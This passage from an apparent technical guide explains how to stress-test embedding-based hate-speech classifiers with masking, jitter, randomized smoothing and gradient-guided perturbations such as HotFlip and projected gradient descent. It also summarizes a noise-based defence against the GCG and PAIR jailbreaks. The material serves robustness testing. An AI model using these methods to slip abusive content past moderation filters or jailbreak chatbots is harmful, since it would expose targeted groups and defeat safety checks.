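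The likely exception is an encoder with Matryoshka training. This method, described formally in *MIC* (2026), applies the training objective to several prefixes of the vector at once, so that the first coordinates alone form a usable embedding. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) tested three such encoders on how often a text's nearest neighbours belong to its own category. The first coordinates did better than either the last coordinates or an equal number from a shuffled order, and their advantage was largest at short lengths. Masking the first block of such an encoder will therefore probably do more damage than masking the last, a problem that random masks avoid. The effect may not be universal, since Takeshita and colleagues found that truncation caused similar losses in two versions of MPNet, only one of which had Matryoshka training.

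The tester must also decide whether to use one mask for every post or draw a fresh one for each. Averaged over many masks, both methods give the same flip rate, because each post's masks come from the same distribution. But a single run with a shared mask can be badly misleading, because zeroing a set of coordinates removes their average contribution, Σwᵢμᵢ over the masked coordinates, from every post's score. In a crowded encoder, one mask might flip most of the flagged posts and the next almost none. Fresh masks average out this variation within a run, and replacing the masked coordinates with their means instead of zero removes the shared shift. A shared mask is still useful for imitating a changed encoder, which also affects all posts together, but the tester needs dozens of masks and should report how much the flip rate varies between them.

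If the tester masks the encoder's output vectors before averaging them, every token should get the same mask, as in feature cutoff. The masked dimensions are then exactly zero in the pooled embedding. If each token gets its own mask, averaging over a long post leaves every pooled coordinate near 1 − p times its original value, where p is the probability of masking a coordinate, so the test mostly shrinks the embedding.

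### What happens when half the dimensions go

Text embeddings can lose a surprising number of dimensions and still work. Takeshita and colleagues removed a random half of the dimensions from the embeddings of six encoders, ten times each. They measured performance on 14 datasets for retrieval (finding the documents that match a query) and 12 for classification, including one of toxic comments.

| Encoder | Coordinates | Classification performance kept | Retrieval performance kept |
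|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 97.4% | 94.6% |
| MPNet-base | 768 | 96.6% | 97.7% |
| Contriever | 768 | 95.4% | 87.3% |
| Sentence-T5-base | 768 | 97.8% | 95.9% |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 98.2% | 99.6% |

(The retrieval figure for E5-Mistral comes from a smaller version of the benchmark.)

The classification benchmark fits a new logistic regression to the shortened embeddings, so these figures do not predict how a frozen hate-speech head will perform.

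In an experiment closer to a masking test, the same study by Takeshita and colleagues removed half of the final hidden vector of two language models, along with the matching output weights, and left the other weights unchanged. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68.1% to about 58%, while Qwen 2.5 7B fell only from 71.8% to 70.9%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, both fell from about 76% to under 5%. A maths solution takes many predictions in a row, so errors probably accumulate. A hate-speech head makes a single decision, as in a multiple-choice question, but the gap between Llama and Qwen suggests that masking damages a frozen head much more in some models than in others.

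Researchers disagree about why embeddings still work after losing so many dimensions. Tsukagoshi and Sasano attribute it to redundancy. gte-Qwen2's embeddings have 3,584 coordinates, but they estimated the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the texts vary locally, at about 22 with classification instructions and 32 to 38 with instructions for retrieval or similarity. Takeshita and colleagues tested related explanations, including crowding and correlation between coordinates, on copies of BERT and T5 that they saved while training the models. None of these measures reliably tracked how well the halved embeddings performed, and the weak correlations they found for T5 had the opposite sign for BERT.

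The team's explanation is that many coordinates are harmful. Removing any one of 430 of E5-large's 1,024 coordinates improved its average classification score, so removing a random half also removes bad coordinates along with good ones. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because removing one coordinate changed the score by only a few ten-thousandths, which could easily be chance. The team also reports that over 20% of MPNet's coordinates were harmful on five of 13 retrieval datasets, but chance could produce a similar figure. If each coordinate independently had a 40% chance of looking harmful on each dataset, about 22% would look harmful on exactly five.

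Much of the result may have a simpler explanation. A dot product between two embeddings is a sum over hundreds of coordinates, and doubling the sum over a random half of them usually gives a good estimate of the whole. This fits the variance formula, which gives a low variance when the sum consists of many small contributions.

How much redundancy an embedding has depends on the task. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) compressed the embeddings of five models and found that classification performance stayed close to its original level, while retrieval generally suffered most. In *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026), five models kept 94–98% of their patent-retrieval performance with 512 coordinates, but the two cases it singles out at 64 coordinates kept only 62.5% and 80.4%. Retrieval depends on fine distinctions between similar texts. Detecting implicit hate speech may too, though separating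 openly abusive comments from polite ones probably does not. A tester should therefore report masking results separately for explicit and implicit posts, because good results on explicit posts could hide losses on implicit ones.

### How redundancy can flatter a classifier

A head may learn to react to a single cue, such as a familiar slur. Suppose the encoder spreads that cue evenly over 100 coordinates, which together contribute the whole 0.9, and b is again −0.5. At p = 0.5, with the surviving coordinates divided by 1 − p, the total has a standard deviation of 0.09. It would have to fall by more than four standard deviations to cross the threshold, which happens with fewer than one mask in 100,000, so the classifier is almost perfectly robust by this test.

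Suppose someone then posts the same insult, replacing the slur with a newly coined word that the encoder does not connect with it. All 100 coordinates lose the cue at once, the total falls to −0.5, and the classifier misses the post. Independent masking cannot simulate this, because it leaves about half the copies of the cue in place and rescaling compensates for the rest. High redundancy therefore protects a classifier when individual coordinates are lost, which rarely happens in use, but not when the encoder misses the cue entirely.

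The result also depends on the coordinate system. Rotating every embedding and the weight vector w in the same way leaves all scores unchanged but changes the information each mask removes. Two classifiers that agree on every possible post can therefore have different flip rates under masking. Jitter with the same σ in every coordinate does not have this problem.

A tester can instead rotate the embeddings onto their principal components, the directions in which the training posts vary most, and mask those. Coordinates that carry the same cue vary together, so their shared signal tends to end up in a few components, and masking those components removes most copies of the cue at once. Tsukagoshi and Sasano trained classifiers on gte-Qwen2 embeddings and scored 84.86 with two principal components, 72.87 with two random coordinates and 87.15 with the full embedding. A few directions can therefore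 hold most of what a classifier needs. However, the largest components may reflect topic or length more than hate, so the tester should check which of them the classifier head uses.

When a classifier head fails under masking, retraining helps locate the fault. The tester applies the same mask to the training and test posts and fits a new head. If the new head does well, the unmasked dimensions held enough information, and the fault was in the old head's weights. If the new head also fails, the mask removed information that the other dimensions could not replace.

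## Adding random or gradient-chosen noise

Masking removes some coordinates completely, whereas jitter moves all of them slightly. For each coordinate i, the tester draws a Gaussian number εᵢ with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and computes

z′ᵢ = zᵢ + εᵢ

The draws are independent, so the noise has no preferred direction, unlike worst-case noise, whose direction the tester chooses from the classifier's gradient.

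### How often jitter flips a linear head

With jitter, the head's total becomes w·z + b + w·ε. The last term is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, so it is also Gaussian, with variance σ²(w₁² + … + w_d²) and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector.

It is easier here to measure the margin on the total than on the score. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a total of 0, so the post about migrants, with a total of 0.4, has a margin m of 0.4. (For another threshold τ, the margin is the distance from the total to ln(τ/(1 − τ)).) The decision flips if the noise moves the total by more than m towards the threshold, so

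P(flip) = Φ(−m / (σ‖w‖))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below x.

In the masking example, each of the 768 coordinates contributed about +0.02 or −0.02 to the total. If the embedding has length one and its coordinates are equal in size, each weight has a magnitude of about 0.55 and ‖w‖ is about 15.4. Noise with σ = 0.012 then gives the total a standard deviation of 0.185. The post's margin is 2.16 times that, so the chance that the noise flips its label is Φ(−2.16), or 1.5%. The table adds two other margins and two stronger noise settings.

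| Margin m | Score | Flips at σ = 0.012 (18°) | Flips at σ = 0.021 (30°) | Flips at σ = 0.036 (45°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 29% | 38% | 43% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 1.5% | 11% | 24% |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | under 0.001% | 0.09% | 3.6% |

The label for the post about migrants flips 24% of the time with jitter at 45°, and just as often when the tester masks half the coordinates and doubles the rest. At the same displacement angle, the two methods add the same variance to the total if all coordinates are equal in size. If they aren't, masking changes the total mostly through coordinates with large contributions wᵢzᵢ, while jitter changes it mostly through those with large weights wᵢ.

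Only the ratio m/‖w‖ affects the flip rate. Doubling w and b doubles every margin and makes the scores look more confident, but the decisions flip just as often. For a linear head, the average flip rate therefore only summarizes how far the posts lie from the decision boundary, and the tester can compute it without drawing any noise. The tester needs to simulate the noise if the head has a hidden layer or the noise enters before pooling.

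Random jitter alone can't flip a linear head's decision in more than half the draws, because it is equally likely to raise or lower the score. If a post flips more often than that, there is another cause, probably the shrinkage from rescaling the embedding to unit length.

### Noise along the embedding and across it

Hase and colleagues, who defend chatbots by adding noise to token embeddings, compared four types of noise. In the table, u is the embedding divided by its length, and n is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ. The last two columns show each type of noise applied to a unit-length pooled embedding with a linear head.

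| Shape | What the tester adds | Standard deviation of the total | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | n | σ‖w‖ | 15.36σ |
| Orthogonal | n minus its part along u | σ√(‖w‖² − (w·u)²) | 15.33σ |
| Soft directional | nᵢuᵢ to each coordinate i | σ√(Σwᵢ²uᵢ²) | 0.55σ |
| Hard directional | n₁u, with one random number n₁ | σ\|w·u\| | 0.90σ |

Isotropic noise is ordinary jitter, spread equally over all directions. Orthogonal noise is almost the same, because it leaves out only the embedding's own direction, which is one of 768. This fits the team's results on the chatbot Vicuna-13B, where both kinds of noise disrupted a jailbreak over the same range of σ.

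Hard directional noise only stretches or shrinks the embedding. To flip the post about migrants, it would have to cut w·z from 0.9 to below 0.5. If the pipeline rescales embeddings to unit length, the noise has no effect. Soft directional noise multiplies each coordinate by its own random factor, so large coordinates receive more noise. On a linear head, it gives the same variance as rescaled masking with p/(1 − p) = σ², so σ = 1 corresponds to masking half the coordinates.

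Hase and colleagues expected a token embedding's direction to carry most of its meaning, so noise along that direction should do less harm to ordinary answers. Their defence makes ten noisy copies of the prompt and chooses each of the first 20 tokens of the reply by a vote across the copies. Hard directional noise at σ = 1.0 cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters, from 94% to 2%. The same noise was less effective against PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the harmful request in natural wording, and cut that attack's success rate from 84% to 30%. With this noise, Vicuna followed the instructions in 27.5% of benign test prompts, down from 47%.

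The best noise shape depended on the attack. Hard directional noise gave the best trade-off against PAIR, and soft directional noise gave the best trade-off against a random-search attack. On Llama-2-7B, orthogonal noise at σ = 0.05 stopped the random-search attack completely, but so did random changes to the prompt's characters. The evidence that direction carries the meaning is therefore suggestive at best. The difference between GCG and PAIR probably matters more for hate speech, since rewording an insult is closer to PAIR.

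Isotropic noise is a sensible default for testing a hate-speech classifier. Orthogonal noise adds almost nothing to the test, and hard directional noise is useful mainly for checking whether the classifier head is sensitive to vector length.

### Taking a majority vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used jitter to build a classifier with a provable guarantee. They start with any base classifier and define a smoothed classifier, which returns whatever answer the base classifier gives most often on noisy copies of the input. Let p_A be the probability of that most common answer. With two classes, no shift of the input shorter than

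R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

can change the smoothed classifier's decision, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

The proof looks for the most fragile base classifier that fits the observed p_A. Suppose someone shifts the embedding by a vector δ, so that the noisy copies now scatter around z + δ. Of all base classifiers that give answer A with probability p_A around z, the one that gives it least often around z + δ is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability of answering A falls to

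Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Every other base classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee holds whatever is inside the classifier.

At σ = 0.012, the head flags 98.5% of noisy copies of the post about migrants. Since Φ⁻¹(0.985) is 2.17, the radius R is 0.012 × 2.17 = 0.026. A shift of that length turns a unit-length embedding by at most 1.5°, while the noise used to establish the radius turned it by 18°.

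The vote is unnecessary for a linear head. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged and that R is the true distance to the boundary, m/‖w‖. Here that distance is 0.4/15.4, or 0.026 again.

For other classifiers, the tester has to estimate p_A by sampling. The procedure in the paper uses 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer and 100,000 fresh ones to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, with a 0.1% risk of error. It abstains if the bound is one half or less. If a tester used 1,000 copies and the classifier flagged 985, the bound would be about 0.969 and the radius would shrink from 0.026 to 0.022. Even if every copy gets the same answer, 1,000 copies can certify a radius of only about 2.5σ, and 100,000 about 3.8σ.

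This takes little time on pooled embeddings. If the noise is added to the token embeddings instead, processing 100,000 copies of one post would take about 80 seconds with E5 and nine minutes with NV-Embed, at the speeds Cheremetiev and colleagues measured.

A larger σ can certify larger radii but makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was 67% accurate at σ = 0.25 and 44% accurate at σ = 1.0. They trained the base classifier on noisy images because a network trained only on clean ones may misclassify the noisy copies.

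The vote need not be decided at one half. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, study safety filters that should keep flagging unsafe content under attack, and flag an input if more than a share τ of its noisy copies look unsafe. The radius becomes

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

With τ = 0.1, the radius for the post about migrants grows from 0.026 to 0.041. But on a linear head at this noise strength, requiring only 10% of the votes has the same effect as lowering the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.44, so the filter also flags more harmless posts.

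### Why the radius does not cover edited text

A radius of 0.026 covers every vector within 0.026 of the original embedding. It protects against a respelling or a swapped word only if the edited post's embedding is within that distance, which the calculation does not determine.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how often edited sentences fall inside such regions. They studied two classifiers, one that recognised people asking whether they were talking to a robot and one that recognised medical queries. They used formal verification, which proves that a network gives the same answer everywhere in a region, and drew a small cube around each sentence's embedding. They then edited the sentences, for example by swapping letters or deleting words, and counted how many edited versions fell inside any of the cubes.

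| Task | Half-width of cube | Cubes proved safe | Edited sentences inside a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Medical queries | 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Robot questions | 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% |
| Medical queries | 0.05 | 5% | 28.49% |

The verifier proved almost all of the small cubes safe, but they contained almost none of the edits. The large cubes contained a useful share of the edits, but the verifier could prove hardly any of those cubes safe. These embeddings had only 30 coordinates, so the figures won't carry over to a modern encoder, but a tester can still count how many edits fall within any certified radius. Casadio and colleagues got a better balance between covering edits and proving safety by drawing each region around the embeddings of actual edits.

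Another problem with adding noise to token embeddings is that distance in embedding space is a poor measure of how much the text has changed. Inserting one word near the start of a post moves every later token down a row, so the table of token embeddings changes almost everywhere. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by using a different kind of noise for each kind of edit: Gaussian noise for insertions, randomly zeroed word vectors for deletions, random reordering for changes of word order, and a distribution that favours close synonyms for substitutions. The resulting guarantees apply to edits of a given kind.

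Other methods add noise to the text itself. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and replaces them with similar ones, and *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes text at random. Delattre and colleagues add Gaussian noise only to images and alter the text token by token. They tested their method on hateful memes whose picture and caption are each harmless alone.

Smoothing can help against real edits even when no guarantee covers them. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, added Gaussian noise inside the layers of BERT and masked the words with the largest gradients. They then attacked a film-review classifier with three programs that search for damaging word substitutions. Average accuracy under attack was 11% after ordinary fine-tuning and 65% with their method. Some of that gain may come from disrupting the search,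 since a classifier whose answers vary randomly near its decision boundary gives an attacker less information. The programs needed more than twice as many queries per text.

A certificate also guarantees only that the classifier's decision stays the same, and that decision is wrong if a small edit, such as removing the name of the targeted group, should have changed the label.

### Following the gradient

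To find worst-case noise, a tester asks which small change to the embedding most reduces the probability of the current decision. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, answered this with one gradient step. They join all the token embeddings of a text into one long vector s, compute the gradient g of log p(y | s), and add

r = −εg/‖g‖

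Here ε is the length of the whole disturbance. In the training method, y is the correct label, but a tester counting flips should set y to the classifier's decision on the undisturbed post.

Because ε limits the noise over the whole text, most of the noise goes to the tokens with the largest gradients. In a hateful post, these may well be the slur or the name of the targeted group. Limiting the noise on each token separately gives a different test, in which the total norm of the noise grows with the square root of the number of tokens.

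Miyato and colleagues designed this noise for training and did not present it as a defence, because an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer.

On a pooled embedding with a logistic-regression head, the gradient of the log-probability of "hateful" is (1 − score)·w, where w is the head's weight vector. Normalizing it gives w/‖w‖, which is the same for every post. The worst direction is therefore −w/‖w‖ for posts the classifier flags and w/‖w‖ for posts it passes.

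*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an older version that keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every coordinate by the same amount ε. On a linear head, this changes the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the running example that sum is about 425, so ε = 0.00094 is enough to flip the post's label. That is less than 3% of the size of a typical coordinate, which is about 0.036. In the paper's test on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

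The sign version gives the exact worst-case noise for logistic regression if the limit applies to each coordinate separately. It suits embeddings less well when some coordinates hardly vary between texts, because it moves those coordinates as far as the others.

One step may miss the worst direction if the boundary is curved. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, take many small steps and, whenever the disturbance leaves the allowed region, project it back. This is projected gradient descent. They use the sign of the gradient, but a version that limits total length is easier to compare with jitter:

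```
function worst_case(z, y, eps, alpha, steps):
    delta = random vector no longer than eps
    repeat steps times:
        g = gradient of loss(z + delta, y) with respect to delta
        delta = delta + alpha * g / length(g)
        if length(delta) > eps:
            delta = delta * eps / length(delta)
    return z + delta
```

Each step increases the loss −log p(y | z + delta), which makes the current decision less likely. If the live pipeline rescales embeddings to unit length, the loss has to include that rescaling. Casadio and colleagues replace the ball of radius ε with a box around the embeddings of real edits, which keeps the search closer to vectors that text can produce.

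The search can stop at a local maximum, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from up to 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found that the final losses were tightly clustered, and they conjecture that no other method that uses only gradients would do much better. That evidence comes from small image networks, so a tester working with text should check that a few restarts reach similar losses. A vector that flips the label may still exist after a failed search. A smoothing certificate rules one out within its radius, but only for the smoothed classifier.

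### The √d gap

For a linear head, the shortest vector that takes a post to the boundary lies along w and has length

m/‖w‖

No shorter vector can change the classification, because adding a vector of length ℓ changes w·z by at most ℓ‖w‖. For the post about migrants, the distance is 0.026, the same as the certified radius.

Jitter of length ℓ has σ = ℓ/√d, so it typically changes the total by only ℓ‖w‖/√d. Setting that equal to the margin gives

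ℓ = √d × m/‖w‖

At d = 768, random noise must be about 28 times longer than the worst-case vector for its typical effect to equal the margin. Noise of that length, 0.72, turns the embedding by 36°, while the worst-case vector turns it by 1.5°. Even then, the decision flips in only 16% of draws, since Φ(−1) = 0.16. At d = 3,072, the noise must be 55 times longer than the worst-case vector.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derived the √d factor for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to curved boundaries that are nearly flat close to the input. They define random robustness slightly differently, as the distance to move along one random direction, either way, until the decision changes. By that measure, the factor varies a lot between directions. At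 d = 768, half of all directions need a vector more than 41 times as long as the shortest one that changes the decision.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied a case between random and worst-case noise, in which they drew a random subspace of k dimensions and looked for the most damaging vector inside it. The factor falls to about √(d/k), so in a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the vector needs to be about ten times as long as the shortest one in the full space. On four image classifiers, with subspaces from the full space down to 1% of it, the measured lengths were on average within 10% of this prediction. The linear formula can't be used to determine whether the boundaries of text encoders are as flat at the token embeddings as those of the image classifiers.

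The post about migrants therefore keeps its label in 98.5% of draws at 18°, but loses it after a shift of 1.5° along −w. More draws won't uncover this weakness, because jitter twice as long as the worst-case vector would flip the post in fewer than one draw in 10⁴⁰.

Training a classifier on random noise also does little to protect it against gradient-chosen noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier while randomly adding or subtracting ε at every pixel. It misclassified 86% of digits altered by the sign method, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise.

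People who rewrite a post to get it past a filter choose their edits, so its embedding doesn't move at random. If eight edits each moved it in an independent random direction, and someone could combine them in any proportion, the √(d/k) rule gives a factor of about 10 instead of 28. Edits that soften a post's tone may be even more effective, because they probably move the embedding towards "not hateful", the direction −w.

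Posts near the boundary of any useful linear head have short flipping vectors, even when the head has learned the right distinction, so a short worst-case vector doesn't prove that the classifier is bad. To interpret the distance m/‖w‖, the tester needs to know how far real edits move an embedding along w.

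## Imitating word and token edits in embedding space

If an encoder ignores context, simple arithmetic gives the distance the pooled embedding moves when someone replaces, deletes or inserts one token. Modern encoders use context, but the result is a useful baseline.

### One token out of twenty

Take a text of 20 tokens whose vectors all have length one and are nearly perpendicular to one another. The pooled embedding is their sum divided by 20. Now replace one token with another whose vector is perpendicular to the rest. The old and new sums share 19 vectors, so their dot product is 19, and each has a squared length of 20. Dividing by 20 doesn't change a vector's direction, so

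cosine = 19/20 = 0.95

which is an angle of about 18°. Replacing k of T tokens gives a cosine of 1 − k/T.

Deleting the token leaves a sum of 19 vectors, with a squared length of 19. The cosine between the original and edited embeddings is then 19/√(20 × 19) = √(19/20), or 0.975, an angle of 13°. Setting the token's vector to zero gives the same angle. Deleting or zeroing k of T tokens gives a cosine of √(1 − k/T), which is the formula for masking coordinates with k/T in place of p. Inserting a token also moves the embedding by about 13°.

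| Tokens in the post | Replace one | Delete one | σ matching the replacement, d = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26° | 18° | 0.017 |
| 20 | 18° | 13° | 0.012 |
| 50 | 11° | 8° | 0.007 |
| 100 | 8° | 6° | 0.005 |

Jitter with σ = 0.012 moves the embedding as far as replacing one token in a 20-token post or five tokens in a 100-token post. A tester who wants the noise to imitate a fixed number of token replacements therefore has to lower σ for longer posts.

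### What context does to the rest of the post

Token vectors from a real encoder are not perpendicular. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compared every pair of tokens within each of 1,000 sentences, and found that they were more alike in RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ELECTRA than in the older BERT. If every pair has cosine c, replacing one of T tokens gives a cosine of

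1 − (1 − c) / (T(1 + (T − 1)c))

With T = 20 and c = 0.5, the embedding turns by only 4°, because most of each token's vector is common to the whole text.

That figure still assumes that the other 19 vectors don't change. *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) measured how much they do in BERT. The team replaced one word with BERT's mask token, then masked a second word as well, and recorded how far the vector at the first position shifted. The shifts followed grammar closely enough that the team could rebuild part of a sentence's structure from them. On one set of sentences, 41.7% of the rebuilt links between words were correct, compared with 35.0% for linking each word to its neighbour.

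These side effects can outweigh the edit. In the 20-token example, replacing a token moves its vector by √2, which moves the average by √2/20, or 0.07. If the other 19 vectors each move by only 0.1 in the same direction, they move the average by 0.095, because averaging barely shrinks a change that nearly all the vectors share.

The position of an edit also matters, which would not be the case if the embedding were a plain average. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) inserted irrelevant text equal to 20% of a document. In models that use rotary position encoding, the average cosine with the original embedding was 0.968 (about 15°) for insertions at the end and 0.819 (about 35°) for insertions at the beginning. Embeddings changed much less in models that use ALiBi, another position encoding scheme, with cosines of 0.999 for insertions at the end and 0.981 at the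 beginning.

The size of an edit in embedding space also depends on which token is changed. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) swapped tokens in film reviews for their nearest neighbours in BERT's vocabulary. Swapping punctuation and numbers moved the token embeddings least, and swapping rare words moved them more than swapping common ones. These differences grew from layer to layer, except in the last. Rare words in hateful posts include slurs and coded terms, so edits to those words may well move the embeddings more than average. Chen and colleagues found that repeatedly inserting certain tokens, such as "lucrarea" in Sentence-T5-base, shifts the similarity between sentences abnormally. A tester who draws replacements at random from the vocabulary should check that a handful of such tokens don't account for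 the result.

The angle between two embeddings does not measure how much the meaning changed. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96, while negating one of the two sentences gave 0.98, so the edit that reversed the meaning moved the embedding less. This is only one example, but *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) found something similar across a dataset. After one to three word changes, averaged embeddings barely separated synonym swaps from random ones.

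There is no agreed figure for how far an edit should move an embedding. *SAGE* (2025), a benchmark for embedding models, treats 1/(1 + p) as the correct cosine similarity between the original and edited embeddings after inserting text p times as long as the original. For p = 0.5 that is 0.67, whereas averaging perpendicular vectors gives 1/√(1 + p), or 0.82.

### From random word edits to zeroed vectors

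The usual source of random edits is Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, who wanted more training data for small text classifiers. They used four operations:

- replacing words with synonyms
- inserting a synonym of some word at a random position
- swapping two words
- deleting each word with probability α

The first three change n = αl words in a sentence of l words, on the reasoning that a long sentence can absorb more changes and keep its label. Values of α around 0.1 worked best. Average accuracy on five tasks rose by 3.0 points with 500 training examples and by 0.8 with the full datasets. Deletion helped most at low α and seriously hurt performance at high α. Wei and Zou expected little gain for pre-trained encoders, the kind relevant here.

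To check that edits preserved labels, Wei and Zou ran the edited sentences through a trained classifier and found that its internal vectors stayed close to those of the originals. This is weak evidence, because a classifier that overlooks a decisive word will also produce similar vectors when that word is changed. Deleting words at α = 0.1 would remove "migrants" from one in ten copies of the post about migrants, and without that word the post ("Those ruin every town they move to") attacks no identifiable group. Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) objected in *AEDA* that deletion loses information. They inserted only punctuation marks, and their classifiers outperformed ones trained on Wei and Zou's edits on all five datasets they tried. In a robustness test, inserting punctuation is less likely to change the correct label, but it also challenges the classifier less.

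Shen and colleagues' cutoff method, whose feature version appears in the discussion of masking, can also remove words without changing the text. Token cutoff sets a token's whole input vector to zero, including the parts that encode its position and segment, and span cutoff does the same to a run of neighbouring tokens. The team zeroes the input because if they zeroed only the token's output vector, the other tokens' output vectors would still contain information about the word.

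Zeroing a word's vector is not quite the same as deleting the word, because the sequence keeps its length and the encoder receives an input that never appeared in training. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared several blank tokens while estimating how much each token in a maths solution contributed to its grade. Models trained on the resulting estimates reached 53.8% accuracy with the padding token, which almost never occurs inside a solution, 52.5% with the average of all token vectors, 51.4% with a zero vector and 50.3% with an end-of-turn marker. The team attributes the lower scores to the zero and average vectors being unfamiliar to the model and the end-of-turn marker having a meaning of its own. The differences are small and the evidence is indirect, but a real, neutral token is the sensible default. For BERT-style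 encoders, the mask token is an obvious candidate because it appears throughout pre-training.

### Estimating a swap from the gradient

Testing every possible replacement takes one encoder run per swap. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a ten-token post has 300,000 possible swaps, which would take about four minutes with E5 at the speed Cheremetiev and colleagues measured. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate the effects of all these swaps from one forward and one backward pass.

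Let L be the classifier's loss, e_a the vector of the current token at some position, and g the gradient of L with respect to that vector. If the vector changes by a small amount δ, then L changes by roughly g·δ. Replacing token a with token b means δ = e_b − e_a, so

change in L ≈ g·(e_b − e_a)

*HotFlip* writes this as the difference ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a, where x is a token's one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. The two forms agree because the lookup table turns x into a token embedding by picking out one row, so ∂L/∂x_b is g·e_b. One gradient per position therefore gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary using only dot products. Wallace, Feng and colleagues used the same formula in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) and found that it converged faster than projected gradient descent.

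If the encoder only averaged its token vectors and the head were linear, the swap would change the total w·z + b by w·(e_b − e_a)/T, so the first-order estimate would be exact for the total but not for the score. The post about migrants has a total of 0.4 and a score of 0.60, where the score changes by 0.24 per unit of the total. If a swap lowers the total by 3, the estimated new score is −0.12, which is impossible, and the true score is 0.07. It is therefore better to apply the formula to the total.

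A real encoder adds errors of its own, chiefly because a token swap is not a small change. Between perpendicular vectors of length one, δ has length √2 and is longer than the vector it alters. The omitted part of the change is

½ δᵀHδ + a remainder that can grow as ‖δ‖³

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error for the same formula applied to activations inside language models, after replacing a token or swapping a name. On the five components with the largest true effects, it ranged from 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. Adding the second-order term reduced the error in GPT-2 on the name-swap task from 18% to 12%, and doing so in five small steps reduced it to 3%. In Pythia-410M, the changes were so large that the one-step correction made matters worse, raising the error from 22% to 47%.

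Gradient estimates are particularly unreliable for attention. When a model already gives one token nearly all its attention, small changes have almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero, though a full swap could redirect the attention entirely. *AtP* (2024) identifies this as a reason the estimates miss real effects. Estimates for separate swaps also don't simply add up, so Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute the gradient after each change.

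The estimate is therefore good for ranking swaps, but poor for counting flips. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) sort the candidates by estimated effect and run the classifier on them in that order, stopping after a set number of consecutive failures. They also compute the gradient with the mask token in place of the word, which requires one pass per position.

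Some swaps also change the correct label, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the two words had similar vectors and the same part of speech, and excluded function words. Under those rules, they could make their word-level classifier mislabel only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

### Editing token vectors or the pooled vector

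People use "token-like edit" for two different practices. In one, the tester changes vectors in the token embedding table and reruns the encoder. If the new vector belongs to a real token, this is exactly equivalent to editing the text, including the effect on how the encoder represents the other tokens.

The tester can instead change the finished pooled embedding without rerunning the encoder. Each of the three common ways to do this can rotate a unit-length, 768-dimensional embedding by the same 18° as replacing a token.

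One way to imitate a word or token edit is to alter a few coordinates strongly. It is enough to add or subtract 0.12 at eight coordinates, a change about three times the size of a typical coordinate. Nothing suggests that an encoder stores each word in a few coordinates, though the test seems to be based on the idea that a word is a local feature of a text. Rotating the coordinate system also changes the results, as it does with masking.

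**Swapping coordinates.** Shuffling 5% of the coordinates, about 38, gives a cosine of roughly 0.95 with the original vector if their values average near zero. This resembles replacing one token in 20 only in the proportion changed. Unlike swapping two words, which changes their order, swapping coordinates 17 and 402 makes the classifier head apply the weights for one feature to the value of another. In an encoder like XLNet, where one coordinate has a value near 180, a single swap involving that coordinate can severely distort the vector.

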